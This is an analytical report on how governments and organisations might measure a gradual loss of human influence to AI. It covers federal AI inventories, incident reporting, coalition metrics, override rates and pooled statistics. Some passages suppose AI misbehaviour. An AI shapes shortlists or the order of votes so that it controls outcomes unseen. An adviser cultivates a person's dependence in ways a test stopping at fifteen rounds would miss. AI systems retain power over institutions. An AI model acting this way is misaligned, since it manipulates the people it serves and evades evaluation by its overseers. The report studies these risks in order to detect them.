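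The experts' numbers may also be too high. Most of the panel were specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other people, and they had no track record as forecasters. Their answers are informed opinions about the future and can't show that human influence has declined.

The expert panel judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. If the panel is right, the people most likely to feel a loss of influence are not the ones who file reports.

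Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a common set of risks, with additions that depend on their sector and on whether they develop, supply or deploy AI. They also want companies to link each precaution to the risk it addresses. Of the top 100 companies, 71 report some precaution, but they rarely make that link. The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary scheme for AI developers and deployers, received reports from 24 organisations in its first round. Its second version, released in May 2026, still has no question about which AI risks organisations face.

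The precedent Saeri and colleagues have in mind is climate reporting. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. That result is encouraging, but companies report emissions in tonnes, which anyone can add up and track from year to year. The reports that Saeri and colleagues propose would name risks and precautions. They would be easier to compare than today's reports, but even if all of them were complete, a reader might still be unable to tell how many decisions people had given up.

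### The US inventory of federal AI

Public agencies have to be more specific. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects an annual inventory of how federal agencies use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies, with limited exceptions, to list their AI use cases even if there has been no accident or complaint. Agencies must also disclose any waivers they have granted from the government's safeguards for AI.

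Agencies report their use of AI by use case, meaning a particular application of AI to a particular task. For each use case reported individually, the agency describes the problem the system is meant to solve, its expected benefits, its outputs and its stage of development. It also states whether it bought or built the system and what data the system uses. If the use is "high-impact", a category that includes many medical devices and biometric identification systems, the agency answers further questions about testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes and appeals.

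Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies. A use case has no fixed size, so a program that sorts one office's post and a model that ranks millions of benefit claims would each count as one. Not every entry describes something in use. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), only 1,818 of the listed systems had reached a pilot or deployment.

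The inventory would show that an agency had adopted a system, but not what share of the agency's decisions the system now made. An agency could remove people from a process step by step without changing its entry. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* came closer to covering this. It dealt with how agencies managed risks as well as what they used AI for, and it included a question on whether a system that affected rights or safety could act without direct human involvement. The question needed only a yes or no, so an agency would give the same answer whether the system acted alone in one case in a hundred or in nearly all of them.

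Entries for high-impact systems may confirm that staff have been trained and that a fail-safe exists, but they also omit how often staff override the system. The supplier's name gives some indication of dependence, since a reader could look for other agencies that buy from the same company, but it doesn't show whether an agency could manage without that company. An appeals process is valuable because it lets a person challenge a decision, but the agency might still be unable to return the whole activity to its staff.

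Federal inventories also give less detail about ordinary office software. OMB now lets agencies report widely used commercial AI tools in consolidated form, which allows them to concentrate individual entries on specialised and high-impact uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. This is a sensible way to save work, and probably suits a search for dramatic harms, but a gradual loss of human influence may happen largely through ordinary tools. If thousands of officials let a general-purpose assistant draft their assessments and gradually stopped changing the drafts, the inventory would record this in less detail than it would a single experimental sensor.

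Comparisons over time are also hard. The official announcement reported 105% growth since 2024, from 1,757 uses. But FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, found 2,133 uses in a later version of the 2024 list, which lowers the growth to about 69%. The number of agencies reporting also rose from 41 to 56.

NASA reported 425 uses of AI, up roughly 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. On the updated base, NASA alone accounts for more than a quarter of the government's growth. FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, whether the overall rise came from better reporting or from new uses, and she said, "It's probably both and also NASA." Someone tracking delegation to AI would need to separate the two, because better reporting of old systems does not shift any decisions from people to AI.

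Definitions have also changed. In the 2024 inventory, about 16% of uses fell into a category for systems that could affect rights or safety. A slightly different "high-impact" category has since replaced it, and FedScoop noticed that its examples no longer mentioned election integrity or imitating people's voices without their consent. A change in the proportion of sensitive uses could therefore come from what agencies do or from the new wording. A shifting baseline like this can hide a slow decline, and this one shifted within a year.

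Agencies have also left out information. The FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image analysis tool, appeared in the Justice Department's AI inventory for 2023 but not for 2024. The 2024 inventory alone doesn't show whether the FBI had stopped using it. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 of them add required information to their inventories and align their data with the guidance. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also calls for better inventories.

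Safeguards for some high-impact uses were also unfinished. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements, and FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that several parts of the Justice Department had not completed their assessments. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that ambiguous descriptions made it hard to tell how good the systems were or who was testing them. He could make that complaint because the department had published its list, and few private companies disclose as much.

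### The UK's record of algorithmic tools

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard includes better questions about human involvement. It applies to central government departments and to public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public. They must publish a record when an algorithmic tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or when people interact with the tool directly. A tool used only for internal administration may not need a record, and bodies can withhold information for reasons such as national security.

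Each record names the team responsible and any outside supplier. It explains what the tool does, why the body chose it, which alternatives it considered and what process the tool replaced. Further fields cover the data, the technical design, the risks and the routes for appeal. Three others come close to the facts needed for detection:

- The field on process integration describes how the tool's output enters a decision.
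- The field on human decisions and review describes what people do with that output.
- The field on frequency and scale asks how much the body uses the tool, for example how many decisions it assists each month.

Suppose a benefits office records that a tool assists 40,000 decisions a month and that a caseworker makes the final decision every time. This count is useful, and the US inventory has no equivalent, but the reader would also need the office's total number of decisions to work out what share the tool assists. The record also omits how often caseworkers depart from the tool's advice. That rate could fall from 20% to 1% without changing the record.

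The description of the previous process could serve as a crude fixed baseline if the office kept the original when it replaced one AI tool with another. Otherwise the "previous process" would soon be the last AI system. The description can also help people return to the earlier method by preserving its outline, but it doesn't record whether anyone still has the skills or how long retraining would take.

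Public bodies have been slow to use the standard. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but only 33 records had been published by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The register has grown since then, but no one can tell how complete it is without a separate list of the tools that public bodies actually use.

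### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit, education, policing and essential public services. Article 73 places the main reporting duty on the system's provider, usually the company that developed it or put its name on it. An organisation that uses such a system and discovers a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

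A serious incident is an event or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It generally has 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, but only 10 days for a death and two for the most serious disruption of infrastructure. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

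Hardly any of these rules are producing reports yet. As *Unmitigated?* notes, the EU has deferred its rules for high-risk systems. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Until the rules apply, a lack of reports is not evidence that no incidents have occurred.

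Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate rule. California has a similar rule for frontier developers, whose reports go to a state agency and stay confidential. Neither rule covers the thousands of ordinary organisations that use the models, where most delegation to AI would take place.

Among the outcomes that count as serious incidents, a breach of fundamental rights is the most likely to capture a loss of human influence. EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a lender unlawfully removed people from such decisions, that could arguably count as a serious incident. But a lender that automated them lawfully, with the customer's consent and a right to human review, would have nothing to report, however many decisions it automated.

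The table shows how far each scheme would reveal the facts that matter for detection.

| | US inventory | UK standard | EU incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions delegated | No | Number of assisted decisions, but no total | No |
| Override rate | No | Role of human reviewers, but not how often they disagree | Only if relevant to an incident |
| Dependence | Some information on suppliers | Supplier and previous process | Sometimes, after a failure |
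| Reversibility | No | Previous process, but no time or cost | Sometimes, after a failure |

A few extra fields could improve the first two schemes. An agency that already reports how many decisions a tool assists could also report its total number of decisions and how often staff override the tool. Incident reporting is harder to fix because the problem is what triggers a report.

### Losses without an incident

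A hypothetical agency makes a million decisions a year. At first, AI settles 100,000 of them and causes one serious error in every 10,000, so the agency reports 10 incidents. Ten years later, AI settles 800,000 and causes one serious error in every 100,000, so the agency reports eight. The reports would show a modest improvement in safety while the share of decisions delegated to AI rose from 10% to 80%.

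A fall in reported incidents is a real improvement, especially for people who would otherwise be wrongly refused a benefit. But incident counts measure only how often the system does harm, and greater reliability may even speed up the loss of human influence by giving staff good reasons to stop checking.

Incident reports would reveal some cases of dependence on AI. If a supplier failed and a hospital could not admit patients for a week because nobody remembered the manual procedure, the report would be strong evidence. EU financial firms already have to report major IT failures, which could expose the same weakness in banks. However, organisations would file these reports only after the fallback had failed, and one that never had an outage could become just as dependent without filing any.

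*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for companies that deploy AI agents. It sets out the failures that can arise when agents interact and identifies who could control those failures. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared it for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The framework covers agents within one organisation, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

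Reid and colleagues recognise that safe agents can combine into an unsafe system, and that some failures are visible only across many organisations. Yet they leave gradual disempowerment outside their scope. As agents replace human judgement, they write, each handover "can look reasonable and remain well controlled" while the handovers together disempower people. They suggest that arrangements without people may outcompete those with people because they are faster and more efficient. Losses such as the dignity of work or control over one's own life aren't economic, so they show up only weakly in a company's risk assessment.

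Reid and colleagues exclude this subject from their technical report and list it among those that need further work. They offer no data showing that the effect is happening. Because of the exclusion, a company could follow the framework carefully without ever asking how much human judgement it had replaced.

Reid and colleagues find that organisations discover incidents internally and routinely fail to share what they learn. Stronger reporting duties could help with that, but they would do less about another problem the framework identifies, in which harm emerges from many reasonable actions and no single contributor is decisive. Under the EU's rules, a provider's duty to report begins when it can connect its own system to a harm. If 10,000 organisations each handed over to AI a small part of the decisions that once gave people a say, no provider could make that connection, so none would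 have an incident to report.

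## How human influence could be measured

If agencies added override rates and total numbers of decisions to their existing reports, readers would learn how much work an AI system does, but less about whether people could get a different outcome if they wanted one. To show that, a report would also have to record who can settle each kind of decision, who chooses the options, and how people use the power they formally keep.

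### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there is no widely accepted metric for the erosion of human decision-making. Their own proposal draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. It uses the idea of a decisive coalition, a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. Such a coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left.

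They propose three metrics:

- The distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle a decision and how widely that power is spread.
- The size of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many decision-makers have to agree.
- The composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

In a committee of five people that decides by simple majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems take two of the seats, people keep a 60% majority and the minimal coalitions still have three members, but only one of the ten is now all human. Six contain two people and one AI, and three contain one person and two AIs.

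| Seats held by AI | People's share of seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each time an AI member replaces a person, people's share of seats falls by the same amount, but the first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect this sort of uneven change, which would not show up in a report on seats alone.

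The count can also mislead, because it treats every member as independent. If the two AI seats run copies of the same model and always vote together, they act as one member with two votes and lose only when all three people vote against them. If each person voted at random, the AI pair would be on the winning side 87.5% of the time, compared with about 69% for any one member of an all-human committee. A useful report would therefore say which model fills each seat.

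Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If the all-human committee abolished two seats and automated those members' work, any two of the remaining three could decide. Every coalition would still be human, but the number of minimal coalitions would drop from ten to three. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a deciding role, as in the table. In agenda control, AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide.

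### A single group that decides everything

In the model's end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Its members get whatever they agree on, and nobody else can get anything without all of them. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a paper on combining individual views into a collective one, sets out when this happens. If the overlap between any two decisive coalitions is also decisive, then a finite body has one smallest decisive coalition, and every other decisive coalition contains it.

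The majority committee does not meet this condition. Members A, B and C can decide together, and so can C, D and E, but the only member in both groups is C, who cannot decide anything alone.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds the condition that whenever the members split into two camps, one camp must be decisive. The smallest decisive coalition then has only one member. For anyone in that coalition, either that member alone is decisive or everybody else is. Everybody else can't be, because every decisive coalition includes the whole of the smallest one, so the member is decisive alone and is therefore a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the general case, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard called a "liberum veto" oligarchy, and treats dictatorship as an oligarchy of one.

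Reaching this structure doesn't prove that people have lost influence. A jury that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, which is decisive for every verdict. A human dictator would fit the description too. Using the end state as an alarm would therefore require checking who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

The mathematics also doesn't show that people couldn't leave the end state. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three practical reasons why they might not. AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. These claims are plausible, but they need evidence that counting coalitions can't provide.

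The metrics work best for bodies with known members and a known decision rule, such as boards, courts and lending panels. Moon and Boudreaux say the metrics apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, which is probably right, but much of what matters for gradual disempowerment is not decided by a defined group. For example, no coalition votes on the price of bread or on which songs become popular. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from culture, markets and the spread of ideas.

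### An AI that only chooses the options

Agenda control causes trouble even in a committee with clear rules. Suppose five people must choose a site for a new hospital, and an AI system with no vote cuts ten possible sites to a shortlist of three. Each of the ten minimal coalitions consists of three humans, just as it would if the committee had drawn up the shortlist itself. But if the AI has dropped the site that all five members would have preferred, no coalition can choose it.

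Deciding the order of votes can be just as powerful. Say that two members rank the shortlisted sites A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a three-person version of this puzzle to show how a result can depend on the path taken to it. In the hospital case, an AI that arranged the votes could get any result:

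- Vote on B against C, then put the winner against A, and A wins.
- Vote on A against C, then put the winner against B, and B wins.
- Vote on A against B, then put the winner against C, and C wins.

No member has to change a vote or be deceived. Circular preferences like these may be rare, but leaving out an option can change the outcome without them.

The coalition metrics can account for the AI's role in the hospital case if the analyst counts the shortlist as part of the decision. For any of the ten original sites to be chosen, the AI must shortlist it and three committee members must vote for it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of three committee members and the AI, so none is all-human. The same committee therefore gets a perfect score or a score of zero, depending on whether the analyst counts only the vote or the shortlist as well.

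People can count AI shortlisting only if they know about it. Boudreaux told RAND that agenda control would be "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. Organisations could make it more visible by keeping a record of the options the AI rejected. In a sample of cases, staff could also write their own list before seeing the AI's, and the organisation could report how often the AI had left out something they wanted. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

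Even an accurate record that a human officer approved every military strike would not show how much influence the officer had over those decisions. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that policymakers have paid little attention to systems that recommend uses of force because they wrongly assume that advice leaves human judgement intact. According to IAPS, these systems structure the choices before a person sees them, and officers under time pressure can't easily verify the recommendations.

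This complicates the RAND recommendation, from Moon and Boudreaux, that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Under a rule that every minimal coalition must include a person, the majority committee could have two AI members but not three. But the hospital committee would satisfy even a ban on AI members, unless the ban also covered whoever prepared the shortlist.

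They also recommend tracking the composition of coalitions over time, checking whether organisations could restore human decision-making, and designing evaluations of how AI affects human agency, including the options available to people. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to apply as new models come out. An audit before release could be useful, but one bank might use a model on its lending panel while another uses the same model to check spelling, and only the banks could report how they were using it.

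### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

For systems without a membership list, Kulveit and colleagues propose indirect indicators. The economic ones include labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI.

Labour's share is useful because statisticians already measure it and have long records. A large and lasting fall would suggest that the economy depended less on people's work. But the share can also fall because of weak unions, trade or high rents. It may also fall too late to be a good warning if wages rise before they collapse, as in Kulveit and colleagues' model. And it measures people's pay rather than their influence. The wages of a courier who follows an app's instructions all day count towards it in the same way as those of a manager who plans the routes.

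Measuring AI's share of GDP would be difficult, because AI's contribution is often included in the price of other goods and services. If a law firm drafts contracts with AI, its clients pay for legal services, and someone would have to estimate how much of the bill to credit to the software. Falling prices can also make AI's measured contribution shrink while its use grows. If AI reviews one million insurance claims at $2 each, insurers spend $2 million. If the price drops to 10 cents and AI reviews ten million claims, they spend only $1 million.

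Counting how many major corporate decisions are made by people or by AI would come closer to measuring influence, but "major" and "made by" are hard to define. A board might approve an AI-written investment plan after ten minutes of discussion, and the company could honestly classify this as a human decision. Another board might use the same system to test a plan that its directors had argued over for months. A report that recorded only who signed each plan would count both as human decisions.

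For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly created. This would detect a shift from human authors to machines, but it could count an AI translation of a human novel as a loss of human influence even if the translation brought the author many new readers. It would also miss the influence of a recommendation system that chose which human-made songs people heard, although that system might have a large effect on which composers could earn a living.

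One proposed indicator of human influence over the state is the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law. Very long and intricate laws could exclude citizens and legislators who lack AI assistance. But tax law was complicated long before AI, and an AI that explained it well could help citizens challenge an official. A law can also transfer a great deal of power while scoring well for simplicity, as in "The agency shall set benefit levels using the approved model."

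AI can also make a once-useful indicator unreliable. In a March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues give the example of public comments on proposed rules. Agencies often take the number of comments, their fluency and their structure as signs of how much people know and care. If everyone uses AI to write comments, those signs no longer track effort or knowledge, even when each comment comes from a real, eligible person. An agency could then report record public engagement while learning less from the comments about what the public wants.

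Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore call for evaluating institutions as a whole. For public comments, that would mean testing whether a change in what people wanted changed what the agency did, which counting comments can't establish.

### Overrides, time and scope

Individual organisations could more easily record the practical signs that Boudreaux listed in his RAND interview: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many.

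A low override rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. For example, two benefits offices might each process 10,000 claims with AI recommendations, and staff at each might override 200 recommendations, or 2%.

- In the first office, 200 recommendations are wrong. Staff correct 180 of them and mistakenly change 20 good ones.
- In the second office, 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Staff correct 150 of them and mistakenly change 50 good ones.

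The first office catches 90% of the errors and the second catches 15%, but their reported override rates are identical. To reveal the difference, each office would need to estimate how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong. It could do this by asking experienced staff to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's advice. This takes time, and staff will sometimes disagree about the right answer, but without an estimate the override rate is almost impossible to interpret.

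A falling override rate is ambiguous. If the AI improves until only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, careful staff will override it less often, but so will staff who have stopped reading the recommendations. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, since staff may be correcting a bad system or adjusting trivial details.

Agreement can also arise because the AI follows the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary committee member, Zelig, who has no views of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three he is always in the majority, which makes him a dictator in the technical sense of social choice theory, although he controls nothing. An AI assistant that had learned its manager's tastes perfectly would have an override rate of zero, even though the manager remained in charge. Checking whether the AI's recommendations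 change when the manager wants something different would show whether it is following the manager.

The time people have to decide is easier to interpret in extreme cases. If a caseworker must approve 400 files in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each and is unlikely to examine any of them closely. Less extreme figures need context. Average time might fall because AI gathers the documents she once had to look for, leaving her more time to think. Or it might stay the same even though she spends less time on each file, because files sit open on her screen while she does something else. Averages also hide differences between cases, so an office should report the time spent on difficult files separately.

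An organisation could report the scope of a system's authority as a list of tasks and limits, such as approving refunds up to $500. But twelve systems that each perform one narrow task, and look modest when listed separately, might together run an entire purchasing process, from detecting a shortage to paying the supplier. The organisation would also need to report which system's output becomes another's input, and where a person can still stop the process.

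Whichever sign an organisation chooses, it has to keep measuring. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only talk, so that the world changes only when someone acts on what it says. The model tracks the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, some of this reliance fades, and messages that encourage dependence convert some of the remaining independence into new reliance:

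Reliance next round = (1 − fading rate) × reliance + cultivation rate × (1 − reliance)

With an invented fading rate of 2% and a cultivation rate of 10%, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 39% after five, 60% after ten and 77% after twenty. A check on the first day would show her making all her own decisions.

Even a longer trial may be too short. Oberman assumes that the adviser is rewarded for the person's approval and asks when the adviser gains by building up reliance. Doing so lowers the reward at first, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough to make up the loss. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy includes cultivating reliance when sessions last sixteen rounds but not when they last fifteen, so an evaluator who stopped at fifteen would see nothing wrong. The result is theoretical and the exact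 threshold is specific to the example, but it is a good reason to distrust a single test before deployment.

### Telling assistance from displacement

Critics could fairly object that much delegation increases people's influence. A tenant who lets AI draft her eviction appeal does less of the writing but has a better chance of keeping her home. Boudreaux told RAND that his own agency had in many ways grown with AI, because he could now build apps and simulations he had never expected to be able to make. A measure that counted every delegated task as a loss of influence would misclassify both cases.

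Kulveit and colleagues did not settle where augmentation ends and displacement begins. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same gap even within military AI, and calls for a formal framework there to define gradual disempowerment. It suggests that long-term studies might then detect a loss of human influence before the worst effects arrive.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes disempowerment from deference, so following an AI's advice doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. It also raises the worry that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without AI but produce work that expresses different values. An organisation could look for this by giving the same cases to both groups. Different decisions wouldn't necessarily show different values, since the mixed teams might just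 make fewer mistakes.

Oberman offers a more exact test, based on what a person can guarantee. For any goal, the person picks the best available plan, and the test then assumes that the adviser sends the messages that damage that goal most. The person's guarantee is the value the plan still achieves. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, relying more on the adviser never raises the guarantee and may lower it.

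Someone can benefit from advice while becoming more exposed to it. In a simplified example, a small business owner chooses a good supplier 60% of the time on her own. Her AI adviser is right 90% of the time, and she follows its advice in 80% of cases.

- With the adviser working as intended, she succeeds in 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84% of cases.
- If the adviser always gave the worst possible advice and she kept following it as often, she would succeed in 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 0% = 12% of cases.

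She is better off than before, but she is less able to secure a good result that doesn't depend on what the adviser does. Reports on her success rate would show only the improvement.

The 12% may not matter if the adviser never turns against her. People rely similarly on honest doctors without feeling disempowered. Oberman defends the worst-case standard with the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people subject to someone else's arbitrary will are not free, even if that person never exercises it. The standard suits gradual disempowerment fairly well, because Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence that protects them whether or not anyone wishes them well. Someone who cares mainly about results would give the 84% more weight.

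The model may make AI look worse than it is, because it assumes that a person either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway. It leaves out someone who learns from the advice and makes a better plan of her own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. This is one of the main ways advice helps people. The model always compares a person with the unaided person she was at the start, although her ability to choose suppliers may decline through lack of practice. If that ability fell from 60% to 40%, her guarantee would shrink from 12% to 8% while she followed the AI just as often.

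Dependence alone also doesn't establish a permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence need not produce disempowerment, and it calls disempowerment permanent only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A report on the business owner would therefore need her results with the AI, her results on a sample of choices she made without it, and evidence of whether she could switch advisers or go back to choosing alone.

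### Decisions without a common unit

Even with perfect records of who made each decision, an analyst would still have to decide how to add them up. Most of the examples so far give every decision the same weight. An analyst could instead weight decisions by the money involved or the number of people affected, and the choice of weights can reverse the trend.

Each year, a hypothetical city decides on 100,000 parking permits, each worth $50 and affecting one person, and awards 100 service contracts, each worth $950,000 and affecting 1,000 people. Over ten years, the share of permits decided by people falls from 90% to 30%. But after some poor automated choices, the city hands more contract decisions back to its staff, and the share decided by people rises from 50% to 90%.

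| Weighting | Human-decided share at the start | Human-decided share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 90% | 30% |
| Money | 52% | 87% |
| People affected | 70% | 60% |

The city could truthfully report a collapse in human decision-making, a strong recovery or a mild decline, depending only on the weights it uses. The number of each kind of decision hasn't changed, unlike in the earlier case of the two lenders.

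Decisions can be weighted equally, by the money involved, or by the number of people affected, but none of these weights is neutral. If all decisions count equally, permits dominate because there are a thousand times as many of them as other decisions. Weighting by money makes a luxury development count for more than a decision about whether a child can stay with her parents. Weighting by people affected treats a slightly later bus and a lost home as equal if each affects one resident.

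Oberman partly supports the view that human influence can't be measured as a single quantity. A wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel freely each have options that the other lacks, so deciding who has more power requires a judgement about which options matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence, but presents it as conceptual shorthand. The scale doesn't specify how influence is divided among people or which decisions they can still contest. A society could score well because a few hundred executives firmly controlled their AI systems, even if everyone else had very little say.

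The objection is weaker when the separate figures agree. If people's share had fallen for both permits and contracts, and the number of each had stayed the same, every set of positive weights would have shown a decline, though analysts could still disagree about its size. Oberman similarly argues that if one position offers every option another does and more, no reasonable measure of power will rank it lower.

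When the figures disagree, the city should publish them separately for each kind of decision, along with the number of decisions, the money involved and the number of people affected. Readers could then apply their own weights and see whether the result depends on the weighting. If the city also wants a headline figure, it should choose the weights before seeing the results and keep them fixed. Otherwise, it could report an improvement in a bad year by switching from weighting by people to weighting by money.

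Some decisions would still be hard to weight because they determine who makes later ones. Suppose one of the 100 contracts gives an AI supplier the exclusive right to run the permit system for twenty years. It would count as one decision, worth $950,000 and affecting 1,000 people. If an official signed it, it would raise the human-decided share, even though it could determine who handles the next two million permits.

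## Ways of combining local reports

Even a good measure of human influence in one organisation reveals little about a whole society unless overseers combine it with measures from others. They could average that measure across many organisations, check which organisations name the same suppliers, or use the records of companies that develop AI. Each method can reveal something that no single organisation can see, but each has weaknesses.

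| Method | What goes in | How overseers combine it | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reports | The same figures from many organisations | Averaging | A trend too small for one organisation to notice | Shared errors and missing reports |
| Supplier registers | Technology contracts and the activities they support | Matching supplier names | Suppliers on which many organisations depend | Tools without a contract, and no record of who decides |
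| Developers' usage data | Sessions with one developer's AI | Automatic classification and counting | Patterns of use across sectors | Other developers' users, and events outside the session |

### Pooled reports on a common form

Suppose that people's share of decisions falls by 1 percentage point a year in every organisation in a country. Each organisation measures its yearly change with a random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points, because the mix of cases varies and staff keep records differently. If the errors are normally distributed, an organisation would record a rise in about 42% of years, even though its real share fell every year.

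Suppose 400 organisations report the same measure on the same form. If their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel out in the average. The standard error, which measures how far the average typically lies from the truth, is 5/√400, or 0.25 points. The drift is four times as large, so overseers could detect it in one year, which no organisation could do alone.

This only works if the errors really are independent. Organisations may share a source of error, such as a software update that changes which clicks count as an override, or a recession that sends unusually difficult cases to every benefits office. Suppose the errors of any two organisations have a correlation of 0.1, which means that a tenth of the variance in each error comes from something they all share:

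Standard error = 5 × √(0.1 + 0.9/400) ≈ 1.6 points

The drift of 1 point is hidden again. The 400 organisations now give about as much precision as ten independent ones. Recruiting more barely helps, because even a million would leave a standard error of 1.58. If the shared error changed randomly from year to year, overseers could average over time instead, but bringing the standard error down to half the drift would take about ten years, by which time people would have lost 10 points.

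Overseers can detect drift better if they know where the shared errors come from. Suppose the 400 organisations use 20 software suppliers, with 20 customers each, and errors correlate at 0.1 only among customers of the same supplier. The standard error is then 0.43, which is small enough for the drift to be visible again. This is one reason for a common form to ask which supplier an organisation uses.

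European financial supervisors already pool reports in this way. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. According to National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*, firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or about 0.18 per firm. At that rate, a typical firm has one every five or six years, which is too few for it to see a pattern. The pooled reports show that about a third of incidents had effects across borders. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* adds that about 29% began with a failure at an outside provider.

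Many reports in the same data are correlated because they came from two events, an outage of the TARGET payment services in February 2025 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April. The supervisors intend to measure future years against 2025, but 2026 could look like an improvement simply because there were no comparable outages.

Missing reports cause a different problem. Suppose half of the 400 organisations lose 2 points and the other half lose nothing, so the average loss is still 1 point. If 90% of the organisations with no loss send reports, but only 30% of those with a loss do, overseers receive 180 reports of no loss and 60 of a 2-point loss. The average loss in those reports is 0.5 points, half the true figure. Asking 4,000 organisations instead of 400 would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

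An organisation may fail to reply because it has handed most of its administration to AI and has nobody left who knows how to fill in the form, not because it is hiding anything. If overseers keep a full list of who should report, they at least know that 160 organisations are missing. Assuming that each of those lost between 0 and 2 points, the true average loss was between 0.3 and 1.1. Reporting that range, though it is wide, is more honest than reporting 0.5.

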